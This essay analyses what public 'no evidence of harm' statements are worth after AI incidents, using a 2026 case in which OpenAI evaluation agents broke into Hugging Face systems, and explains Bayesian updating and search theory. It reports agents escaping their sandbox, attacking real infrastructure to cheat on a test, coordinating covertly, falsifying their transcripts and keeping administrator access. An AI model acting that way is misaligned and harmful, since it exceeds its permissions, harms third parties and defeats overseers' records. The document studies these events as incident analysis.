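# What "no evidence of harm" is worth after an AI incident

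## What organisations say after an AI incident, and what they leave open

An absence statement is a public claim that a search or investigation found no evidence of some harm. Companies have made such statements about data breaches for years. In 2026 they also made them about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, for example by running commands or using websites. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the computers behind its live service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had "found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that users host on the site).

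The statement should somewhat reduce the worry of anyone who downloaded a model from Hugging Face that week. How much depends on the detection probability, which is the probability that the search would have found the harm if it had occurred. If Hugging Face had compared every public file with a copy saved before the intrusion, it would have caught almost any change, and finding nothing would be almost conclusive. But staff could truthfully have published the same sentence after glancing at a handful of alerts. Hugging Face did not describe its check of the public files, and it published the disclosure while its investigation was still running.

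### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which in July 2026 was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company had reduced its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, agents that should have had no open internet connection gained one on July 8, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13.

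In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. As far as the investigators could reconstruct, the agents were trying to cheat on the test by looking for solutions, or for clues about the scoring, on Hugging Face's servers.

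OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one machine and administrator-level access to a cluster of others, collected credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets on the site. Hugging Face published its own reconstruction on July 27. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, an internal database, and one stored object that held 136 keys. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, which Hugging Face describes as the actions "that we were able to recover" (quoted in Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

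Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to their own evaluation. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and on July 21 the company publicly disclosed the incident. So on July 18, five days after the attack ended, OpenAI's security staff could have truthfully said that they had no evidence of OpenAI agents attacking Hugging Face.

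Three groups investigated. Hugging Face worked with outside forensic specialists and relied heavily on a log, which is a computer system's record of events such as logins, file reads and network connections. It used AI models to read more than 17,000 logged events. OpenAI ran its own investigation and engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The third group, Wijk and Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them, a set they judged nearly complete. A transcript is the record of one agent's run, with its actions, the results it got back and often its written reasoning.

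The terms of that outside review limit how far it can be cited as confirmation that nothing worse happened. OpenAI set the period in scope, June 26 to July 13, which excludes July 19, when agents gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI's own investigation process was also out of scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI's statements about harm to its own customers therefore rest on its own work and on the findings that its advisers validated, and the METR and Redwood review adds no independent support.

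### Four kinds of absence statement

Organisations phrase an absence in roughly four ways, and the phrasing affects how much a reader can check.

Some organisations state flatly that there was no impact. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the events "did not affect OpenAI customer data, product functionality, or availability". This is a claim about what happened, with no mention of a search for harm. A company can know this only if it searched thoroughly enough that it would almost certainly have found the harm, or if it has some reason to think the harm was impossible. The sentence gives neither ground. It also concerns only OpenAI's customers, so it leaves out Hugging Face's customers, some of whose data the agents did reach.

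A more cautious statement is that there is no evidence of impact, which is a claim about the speaker's knowledge. OpenAI used this form for a separate event, in which agents replaced a trusted piece of software in one of its internal stores with their own version. The company confirmed the replacement but "found no evidence that another workload pulled or executed the substituted image". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used similar wording about its own incident. Between July 25 and July 28, agents it was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". On its own, such a statement is hard to falsify, because it would be true even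 if nobody had looked. Readers can start to assess AISI's claim because the report also explains that staff reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, using automated scanning of the transcripts and manual analysis by experts.

An organisation can also describe its search in the statement itself, in the form "we searched these records and found nothing". Wijk and colleagues knew that agents had experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions, and estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained such falsification. All the cases they found were small and obvious. They "looked for and did not find" subtler ones, but added that a sufficiently successful falsification might not be visible in the transcript. Readers learn from this what the investigators examined, what they were looking for, and one way they could have missed it.

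Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is a less obvious case of the same form. After the OpenAI disclosure, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, which made up three incidents, it found that a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The paper reports harm, but it also implies that no such access occurred in the other 141,000 runs, and that implication is only as reliable as the review's ability to recognise a break-in.

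Finally, an organisation may say that the system held nothing that could be harmed. Anthropic wrote in the same post that its test infrastructure "has no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data". This kind of claim depends on how engineers built the system, not on a search for traces, and it settles the question if the description is accurate. The three incidents, however, happened because test machines had live internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that supplied the test environment knew it. That mistake does not mean Anthropic was wrong about the environment's other boundaries, but a reader would reasonably want to hear that somebody had checked them.

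Real statements mix these forms, and press accounts change them. Hugging Face's sentence of July 16 went on to say that its software supply chain, meaning the container images and packages it publishes, "was verified clean". That is a stronger claim than "no evidence" because it asserts both a check and a result. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) merged the two claims, reporting only that the company "hasn't seen evidence" of tampering with any of these things, including the supply chain. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* instead overstated AISI's careful wording, reporting that "none of the attempts caused real-world harm". An absence statement is therefore best judged from its original text.

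### Naming the harm

Even the original text is of limited use until the reader knows which harm is in question. A harm hypothesis is a specific harm that somebody is asking about, preferably with a system and dates, such as agents copying private records out of Hugging Face's dataset servers between July 11 and July 13. The harm needs to be specific because a search's probability of detection depends on the harm. Comparing public files with older copies would very likely reveal an altered file, but it would not reveal a copied one, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

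Words such as "impact", "affected" and "real-world harm" hide this. AISI, for example, reports that some of the agents' actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances, but that it identified no real-world harm. The second claim depends on where AISI drew the line between effect and harm. Hugging Face was more careful. Its July 16 disclosure reported separately on four questions: intruders had accessed internal datasets and credentials; the company was still assessing whether they had reached partner or customer data; it had no evidence of tampering with public content; and it had verified the supply chain. A reader who summarised these as "no harm to customers" would have had to retract that eleven days later, when the reconstruction reported the five customer datasets.

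It helps to separate at least five harms in incidents like these: somebody may have read data, copied it out, altered it, kept access to the system, or later used credentials stolen from it.

Reading is the hardest of these to detect afterwards. One GPT-5.6 agent read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset on Hugging Face. Nothing in the dataset would reveal that, so an investigator depends on a record of the access. Copying data out also creates a second copy, which the owner may be unable to get back. OpenAI reports that agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Investigators may find network records of such a download, or the copy may turn up somewhere. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its databases, but, as Dubach points out, that finding covers only the nodes the company examined and does not establish that no data was taken.

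Alteration is different because the altered thing can itself serve as evidence, if someone has a clean version to compare it with. Agents changed a private Hugging Face source repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but the proposal was closed without a merge or release. "No unauthorised software shipped" can therefore be true even though agents had write permission and used it. OpenAI later reported that an agent had repurposed a public Hugging Face dataset repository to hold private data. Whether this conflicts with the July 16 statement about public datasets depends on whose repository it was and whether adding files counts as tampering.

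Kept access means an intruder has left behind an account, a key or some other way back in. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created in its systems. The day before, agents in a separate test run, using a different model, had come across key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. A search for activity in progress could easily have missed that key material while it was unused.

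Stolen credentials can be used to cause harm in other places and at later dates. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model obtained a security company's credentials and used them to enter more of that company's infrastructure. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the intruders had touched, and advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Those steps reduce the chance of later misuse, but even a thorough search that ended in July could not have found misuse that began in August.

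The records that would show harm may also belong to someone other than the organisation making the statement. AISI's transcripts contain what its agents sent to strangers and what came back, but not necessarily what happened afterwards on a recipient's computer. The victims may know even less. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Outsiders usually cannot determine whether harm occurred either. After an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian Medicare statistics portal, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs by late September, when Martin (2026) reported on the dispute in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*.

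## How much a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of harm

A reader who cannot inspect the records can still work out how much an absence statement should change their estimate of the probability of harm. They need the prior, p, which is the probability they gave to harm before they knew the result of the search, and the detection probability, d. Together these determine the posterior, which is the probability of harm given that result. The values of p and d in the worked examples below are illustrative, except where they come from a named source.

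### The update formula

Imagine 1,000 incidents that look the same from outside. In 300 of them agents copied private data, so p is 0.30. Investigators search every case in the same way, with a d of 0.5, so they find the copying in 150 of the harmful cases and miss it in the other 150. They also find nothing in the 700 harmless cases, which brings the total to 850 null results. Agents did copy the data in 150 of those 850 cases, so the posterior is 150/850, or about 0.18.

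In general, the share of cases with harm that the search misses is p(1 − d), and the share without harm is 1 − p. Together they make up all the null results, and they add up to 1 − pd. Therefore:

posterior = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Prior p | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

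The arithmetic is simpler with odds. The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so a prior of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A null result multiplies the odds by 1 − d:

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − d)

With d = 0.9, the odds of harm fall to 0.043, a probability of about 0.04. The multiplier is a likelihood ratio. It is the probability that the search finds nothing if harm occurred, divided by the probability that it finds nothing if no harm occurred. The first probability is 1 − d and the second is 1.

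Small errors in d matter far more when d is high. Raising d from 0.10 to 0.19 lowers the multiplier only from 0.90 to 0.81. Raising it by the same nine points from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the multiplier from 0.10 to 0.01, which makes the remaining odds ten times smaller. An organisation that says its search was nearly certain to find the harm therefore needs good support for the last few points of d.

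Forensic scientists use the same ratio. *More on the question ‘When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?’* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which police arrest a man 20 minutes after an attack in which the victim spat several times on the attacker's face and T-shirt. The suspect says he never met her, and the laboratory finds only his own DNA on his shirt. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the victim's saliva left no recoverable DNA, which is 1 − d.

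In their reverse case, everyone agrees that the attacker spat on the victim, but the laboratory finds no foreign DNA on her shirt. This time the null result doesn't favor either the suspect or an unknown attacker as the culprit, because both would have been equally likely to leave no trace. Investigators of an AI incident can face the same situation when they know that somebody broke in but not who. Finding no signs of one company's agents does not help clear that company if any other intruder would have been just as likely to leave none.

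### Searches that raise false alarms

The simple formula assumes that a search never reports harm where there was none, but automated scanners often do. If f is the probability that the search reports harm when none occurred, a null result multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − d)/(1 − f) instead of 1 − d. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives an equivalent formula, using the medical terms sensitivity for d and selectivity for 1 − f.

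*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the ratio to red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, the multiplier when it fails is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If it instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, the multiplier is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. For a reader with a prior of 0.30, a failure of the first procedure lowers the probability that the model is unsafe to about 0.05, while a failure of the second lowers it only to 0.22, although d is 0.9 for both.

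Staff investigating an incident usually follow up each alert and dismiss the mistaken ones before the organisation publishes anything. If they do this well, f is close to zero for the investigation as a whole, and the simple formula is good enough. But staff can also dismiss a real alert by mistake, so the estimate of d has to count those dismissals as misses.

### Degrees of harm

The size of the harm also matters, because a search that would almost certainly find a large leak may easily miss a small one. The same method works with more than two possibilities, such as no leak, a small leak and a large leak. The updated probability of each is its prior times the probability that the search would find nothing in that case, divided by the sum of these products so that the results add up to 1.

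| Possibility | Prior | d | Prior × chance of a null result | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.70 | none | 0.70 × 1 = 0.700 | 0.83 |
| Small leak | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.140 | 0.17 |
| Large leak | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.006 |

The total in the fourth column is 0.845. The null result lowers the probability of a large leak from one in ten to about one in 170 but barely changes the probability of a small one, so if there was a leak, it was almost certainly small.

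This result should reassure the organisation more than an individual customer. Suppose the small leak would expose 100 records and the large one 10,000. The expected number of exposed records falls from 1,020 to about 76, but a customer who worries about being among the 100 has learned very little. Hugging Face's finding of no bulk extraction is likewise better evidence against a large leak than a small one, since a bulk transfer is much easier to notice than a query that returns ten rows.

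### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that the motto "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence" is false in many ordinary cases. Some people would use the motto to reject the reasoning in this section. In the paper's two examples, Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, said it in 2002 after UN inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it against people who concluded from the lack of evidence for intelligent life on other planets that there is none.

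The probability of harm before a search is the average of the probabilities after a find and after a null result, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If a find would raise the probability, a null result must therefore lower it. With p = 0.30 and d = 0.5, the search has a 0.15 chance of finding harm, which would raise the probability of harm to 1, and a 0.85 chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 0.176. The weighted average is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.176 = 0.30.

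Stephens attaches three conditions: the person must not already be certain of the hypothesis, the evidence must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the person must consider everything they know. Stephens's example is the absence of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, which is normally evidence that no bear has visited. It is not evidence if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin, or if nobody went outside to look, since they would then see no tracks whether or not a bear came. The OpenAI agents that falsified their own transcripts acted like this friend. The more skilfully an agent can falsify its transcripts, the lower the d of any search that relies on them.

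Stephens's proof gives the direction of the change but not its size, which is what worries medical statisticians. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to doctors calling trials "negative" when they were too small to show anything. They cite a survey of 71 trials from 1978 and 1979, none of which had found a significant difference between treatments. Only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

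Their starkest example is a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, octreotide and sclerotherapy. The trial's researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. That gave the trial a 5% chance of a statistically significant result if a worthwhile difference existed, so d was 0.05. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with cure rates 20 percentage points apart. The false-alarm correction weakens the evidence further. By the usual convention, a trial of two identical treatments also has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. If f is 0.05 as well, the multiplier is 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the lack of a significant difference should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether the treatments differed.

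People can still misinterpret a weak search after it has been repeated many times. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after heart attacks. Only five trials found a significant effect, yet the combined data showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors who counted nineteen null results against five positive ones would have drawn the wrong conclusion, because each trial had only a modest chance of detecting the benefit. Altman and Bland suggest that anyone who hears "there is no evidence" should first ask whether there is any information at all.

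The philosopher Elliott Sober discussed this question in 2009, using fossils as a central example. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms once existed, but very few organisms leave fossils that people find. Failing to find an intermediate is therefore evidence against common ancestry, but extremely weak evidence. Sober thinks the motto is popular because people see no harm in saying that something makes no difference when it makes only a small one. He also considered observation selection effects, in which the method of observation limits what can be found. A fishing net with wide holes catches no small fish whether or not the lake contains any, so its d for small fish is zero. A review that reads only the records that triggered an alert likewise has a d of zero for any harm that triggers none.

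Psychologists reached a similar position by studying the argument from ignorance, which logic textbooks list as a fallacy ("ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't"). Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, hold that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, and that other arguments of the same form are good. The strength of such an argument depends largely on how complete its source is. A train timetable lists every stop, so if a station is missing from it, the train does not stop there.

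Most sources are less complete. In one example from Hahn and colleagues, the organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". The remark is worthless if nobody has replied, but it becomes stronger evidence that Smith is coming as more people reply, and it settles the matter once everyone has. Similarly, a company's statement that no customer has reported misuse of their data is worth something only if affected customers would have noticed the misuse, connected it with the incident and told the company.

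Once somebody states d, the probability that the search would detect harm if there were any, the remaining disagreement is mostly about wording. Suppose a search has a d of 0.05 and raises no false alarms. For a reader who starts at 0.30, a null result lowers the probability of harm to 0.29. Stephens can correctly call this evidence of absence, and Altman and Bland can correctly say that nobody should rely on it. At d = 0.99 the probability falls to 0.004, and Altman and Bland would have no complaint, since they object to low power rather than to null results as such. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* uses a medical research convention that reserves "evidence of absence" for a likelihood ratio below 1/3 and "absence of evidence" for a ratio near 1. For a search without false alarms, a ratio below 1/3 requires a d above about 0.67.

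The motto also blurs the difference between negative evidence and missing evidence. *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?* (Thompson and Scurich, 2018) defines negative forensic evidence as the failure to find a trace after looking for it. Taroni and colleagues contrast this with missing evidence, where nobody looked or nobody reported the result. A statement that there is no evidence of harm can rest on either, but only negative evidence justifies lowering the probability of harm.

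### The rule of three

Organisations that run many tests or many agents often report that no harmful events occurred in n runs. The standard way to interpret such a result comes from a 1983 paper by the medical statisticians James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is at most about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

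The 3 comes from finding the event rate at which the chance of seeing no events is 5%. If the event has probability r in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. For small r, this equals 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reworks Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the upper bound is 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the new one could still cause them twelve times as often. For AI tests, Kaur calculates that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, and that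 a model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts would still pass a test of that size 59% of the time.

The rule assumes that somebody would see every event, but a data leak is easier to overlook than a patient's serious reaction in a hospital. If reviewers recognise each harmful run with probability d, the rule bounds only the rate of recognised harmful runs, so the bound on the true rate is about 3/(nd). AISI reviewed 122 runs and found no real-world harm from them. The upper bound is therefore about 2.5% per run if all harm would have been visible in the transcripts, and about 12% if only one harm in five would have been.

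The rule is also easy to apply to the wrong question. It bounds how often harm would occur in further runs of the same kind, but people affected by an incident usually want to know whether harm occurred in the runs that have already taken place. If d is 1, finding nothing shows that no harm occurred in those runs, however small n is, though the rate in future runs stays uncertain. If d is below 1, both questions remain open, and the update formula is the right tool for the question about past runs.

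AI agents can also violate the assumption that trials are independent. The agents in the OpenAI incident shared a message board, so counting each as a separate trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Kaur roughly corrects for correlation between trials by dividing n, the number of trials, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

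When an agent fails every test, how much that shows about a long task also depends on how much progress the agent loses with each failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where testers start an agent at each step ten times and it fails every time. It calculates how many attempts the agent can make in deployment while the testers remain 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task at some point in deployment is at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has completed. Intruders often keep what they have gained, such as the leftover key material that OpenAI's agents reused.

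### Where a prior can come from

The facts of an incident narrow the range of p considerably, although nobody can read p directly from the logs. These facts are usually more relevant to some harm hypotheses than to others.

An estimate of the probability of harm naturally starts with the access the agents gained, since they could not harm what they could not reach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Before any search, harm to one of those platforms is therefore more likely than the same harm to a site chosen at random.

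The probability of each kind of harm also depends on what the agents were trying to do. They wanted solutions to a test, so it is quite likely that they copied datasets that might contain solutions. It is less likely that they tampered with public models, because that would have gained them nothing. But their goal is only a rough guide to what they did, since they also moved private data into public datasets, presumably because they needed somewhere to put it.

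A reader can combine the two considerations by estimating p as the probability that the agents could do the harm, multiplied by the probability that they did it if they could. For altering public models, a reader might put these at 0.5 and 0.1, which gives a prior of 0.05. For copying private data, the estimates might be 0.9 and 0.6, which gives a prior of 0.54. If one search for each harm has a d of 0.5 and both find no evidence, the probability falls to about 0.03 for altered models but only to about 0.37 for copied data.

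Comparable incidents are the third source, and the hardest to use well. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which the agents tried to cover their tracks. These incidents show what agents sometimes do, but not how often they do it, because the report doesn't give the number of uneventful runs and includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Track-covering also affects both numbers in the formula, since it makes harm more plausible and a search less likely to find it.

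Anthropic's review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate could serve as a starting estimate of the chance of unauthorised access in an arbitrary run of the same kind of test, but it would be badly wrong as a prior for harm in an incident where the agents are already known to have broken in.

A good comparison can change the estimate a great deal. In the contrast agent example, Winkler and colleagues suppose that a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15%, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. That prior belief has about the same weight as data from 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the doctor's estimate falls to 0.022%, with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.11%. The rule of three, which ignores the old agent, gave an upper limit of 1.8%.

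Statisticians have several standard ways to represent ignorance, and Winkler and colleagues show that these disagree when there are zero events. For the same 167 patients, the upper bounds range from nearly zero to 1.8%, so starting from ignorance does not make the estimate objective. A prior of 0.5 for any unknown harm has a similar problem. Someone who gave 0.5 to each of the five harms (reading, copying, altering, kept access and later misuse of credentials) and treated them as independent would be 97% sure that at least one had occurred.

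The prior, p, must not already reflect the search result. A reader who lowers p because the company sounded reassuring, and then applies the formula to the company's null result, counts the same evidence twice.

### Why a report should state d

Readers of an incident report will reasonably disagree about p. A security researcher who has seen many intrusions, a customer with sensitive files on the server and the company's own lawyers will start with different estimates, but they can all use the same d. If a company publishes only its conclusion that harm is unlikely, readers cannot tell how much of that confidence comes from the search and how much from the company's own prior. If it also publishes d, they can calculate the probability of harm using their own p.

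When d is high, disagreement about the starting probability also matters less. In the table above, readers who start at 0.05 and 0.70 end at 0.0005 and 0.02 after a search with d = 0.99, which is close enough for them to agree for many purposes. With d = 0.1, they end almost where they began.

Readers also differ in how much they stand to lose. By a threshold Kaur derives, it makes sense to act as if there was no harm only when the odds of harm are below 1/L, where L is how many times worse it is to wrongly assume safety than to take an unnecessary precaution. For somebody who starts with a 0.30 probability of harm and considers a missed harm ten times as bad as a needless precaution, a null result is sufficient if d is at least 0.77. If the missed harm is a hundred times as bad, d has to be at least 0.98. Replacing an access token takes a few minutes and a stolen one can be used to do serious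 damage, so a Hugging Face user could reasonably have replaced theirs even after a search with d = 0.9 found nothing.

The investigators are usually the only people who can estimate d, because they know which records they had and how closely they read them. Their estimate will be uncertain, and the value used in the formula should reflect that. Suppose they think d is 0.99 if the logs are complete and 0.5 if they are not, and consider the two equally likely. They should then use the average, about 0.75. A reader who starts with a 0.30 probability of harm would end at 0.10, rather than the 0.004 that a d of 0.99 would give.

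Winkler and colleagues show how a cautious number can mislead people who use it for something else, which is a reason not to publish a deliberately low d. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three's cautious upper bound for the false-positive rate gave a probability of 0.018 that she had the disorder, about a third of the 0.053 given by their best estimate of the rate. They recommend candour instead, which for an incident report would mean giving a best estimate of d with a range around it. Even with a range as wide as 0.5 to 0.8, a reader who started with a 0.30 probability of harm could conclude that it is now between 0.08 and 0.18.

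## Search theory: how detection depends on where and how hard one looks

Investigators who want to estimate d have to judge how good a search was that found nothing. Navies and rescue services often face the same problem, and search theory is the mathematics they use for it. It began during the Second World War in the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, which wanted an efficient way to find enemy submarines. Bernard Koopman, the founder of the field, set out the theory in a 1946 report.

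Lawrence Stone, who wrote *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975), came to the subject through the 1968 search for the lost nuclear submarine *Scorpion*. *Search Theory* (2017), a profile published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, recounts that he spent seven weeks at sea advising the search ships. They eventually found the wreck within 200 yards of the most probable spot on a map drawn by his colleague Tony Richardson. Koopman disliked the work's use of subjective probabilities, which express informed judgement rather than measured frequency, but Stone thinks the theory is hard to apply without them. Investigators of an AI incident are in Stone's position, because the incident happened once and they cannot rerun it many times to count the outcomes.

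### How hard one looks

Imagine an aircraft crew looking for a raft somewhere in a patch of sea. They see the raft if it comes within a certain distance on either side of the aircraft, and the full width of that strip is called the sweep width. Multiplying the sweep width by the distance flown gives the area swept. The theory compares this with the size of the patch:

z = effort × sweep width / area

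Effort here is the distance flown. If the crew fly perfectly spaced parallel lines and never overlook a raft inside the strip, d equals z until z reaches 1, when they have swept the whole patch. If they wander, they cross some water twice and miss some entirely.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives d for the wandering crew by cutting their path into n short pieces. Each piece has a chance of z/n of passing over the raft, so it misses with probability 1 − z/n. If the pieces fall independently of each other, they all miss with probability (1 − z/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−z) as n grows. This gives the random-search formula:

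d = 1 − exp(−z)

With z = 1, the crew have flown far enough to sweep the whole patch once, but d is only 63%. Doubling the effort adds 23 percentage points, raising d to 86%, and tripling it adds another 9, raising d to 95%.

Most organised searches do better than a random search and worse than one with perfect parallel lines. To reach a d of 79%, a crew with perfect eyesight and perfect spacing needs z = 0.79. The crew needs z = 1.0 under the Coast Guard's usual model of visual search, and z = 1.56 if it wanders at random. When the crew has only a small chance of noticing the raft at any distance, even an orderly search has a d close to the random-search value.

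When analysts search server logs, the area is the activity in which the harm could have occurred, the effort is the time spent reading, and the sweep width is the amount of activity an analyst can check per hour closely enough to notice the harm. Suppose analysts must cover 6,000 hours of server activity, and each can check 20 hours of it per working hour for signs of a bulk download. After 300 working hours, z is 1, and d is about 0.63 if the analysts follow leads back and forth through the logs. If they are looking for small, slow copying and can check only five hours of activity per working hour, the same effort gives a z of 0.25 and a d of about 0.22.

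The sweep width thus depends on the object as well as the searcher. Rescue services measure it in field trials, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *A Simple Guide to Conducting Ground Search and Rescue Detection Experiments* distinguishes between an adult's body and a dropped glove. A company that reports how many hours its staff worked has given only one of the three numbers needed to calculate z. It could avoid the diminishing returns of wandering by having software check every file once, which is much closer to searching in parallel lines.

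In the random-search formula, d approaches 1 as search effort grows. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) proves that the true detection probability for a stationary object also approaches 1 as search time grows, if searchers follow the optimal plan. But no amount of time helps if the harm left no trace where they are looking.

### Where one looks

To estimate their chance of finding an object, rescue planners multiply the probability that it is in the area they search by the probability that they will detect it if it is there. If there is a 60% chance that a raft is in the search area, and a 75% chance that the crew will spot it if it is, their chance of finding it is 45%.

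The d in the update formula corresponds to this product, calculated assuming that the harm occurred somewhere. Suppose that if an agent copied private data, it did so from system A with probability 0.6 and from system B with probability 0.4. Investigators search only A, where they would detect any copying 90% of the time. Their d for the whole question is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and a report that gave it as 0.9 would be badly misleading.

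The search finds nothing. In A, the probability that the agent copied the data and the investigators missed it is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. In B, it is still 0.4, because nobody looked there. If the copying happened at all, the probability that it happened in B is now 0.4/0.46, or about 0.87.

This shift also determines where to look next. If the copying happened, a second, equally good search of A would have only a 12% chance of finding it, while a poor search of B that detects 30% of cases would have a 26% chance. Staff may prefer to search A again because they have better tools for it, but they would learn less.

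If the prior probability of copying was 0.30, finding nothing in A lowers it to 0.16, but the probability that the agent copied data from B rises from 0.12 to 0.14. A company can therefore truthfully announce a reassuring result that should make B's users slightly more worried. This increase assumes that the agent copied from only one system, just as a wreck lies in only one place. If agents that copy from one system usually copy from the other too, finding nothing in A lowers the probability for B as well.

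In an incident, a "place" is a combination of a system, a time window and a type of harm. The next table divides one harm hypothesis, that agents copied private records, into four such places. Its values are illustrative.

| Where the copying might have happened | Probability, if it happened | d there | Probability missed | Probability after a null result, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset servers, during the known attack | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
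| Internal databases, during the known attack | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Either system, in the weeks before | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Customer accounts, later, with stolen credentials | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

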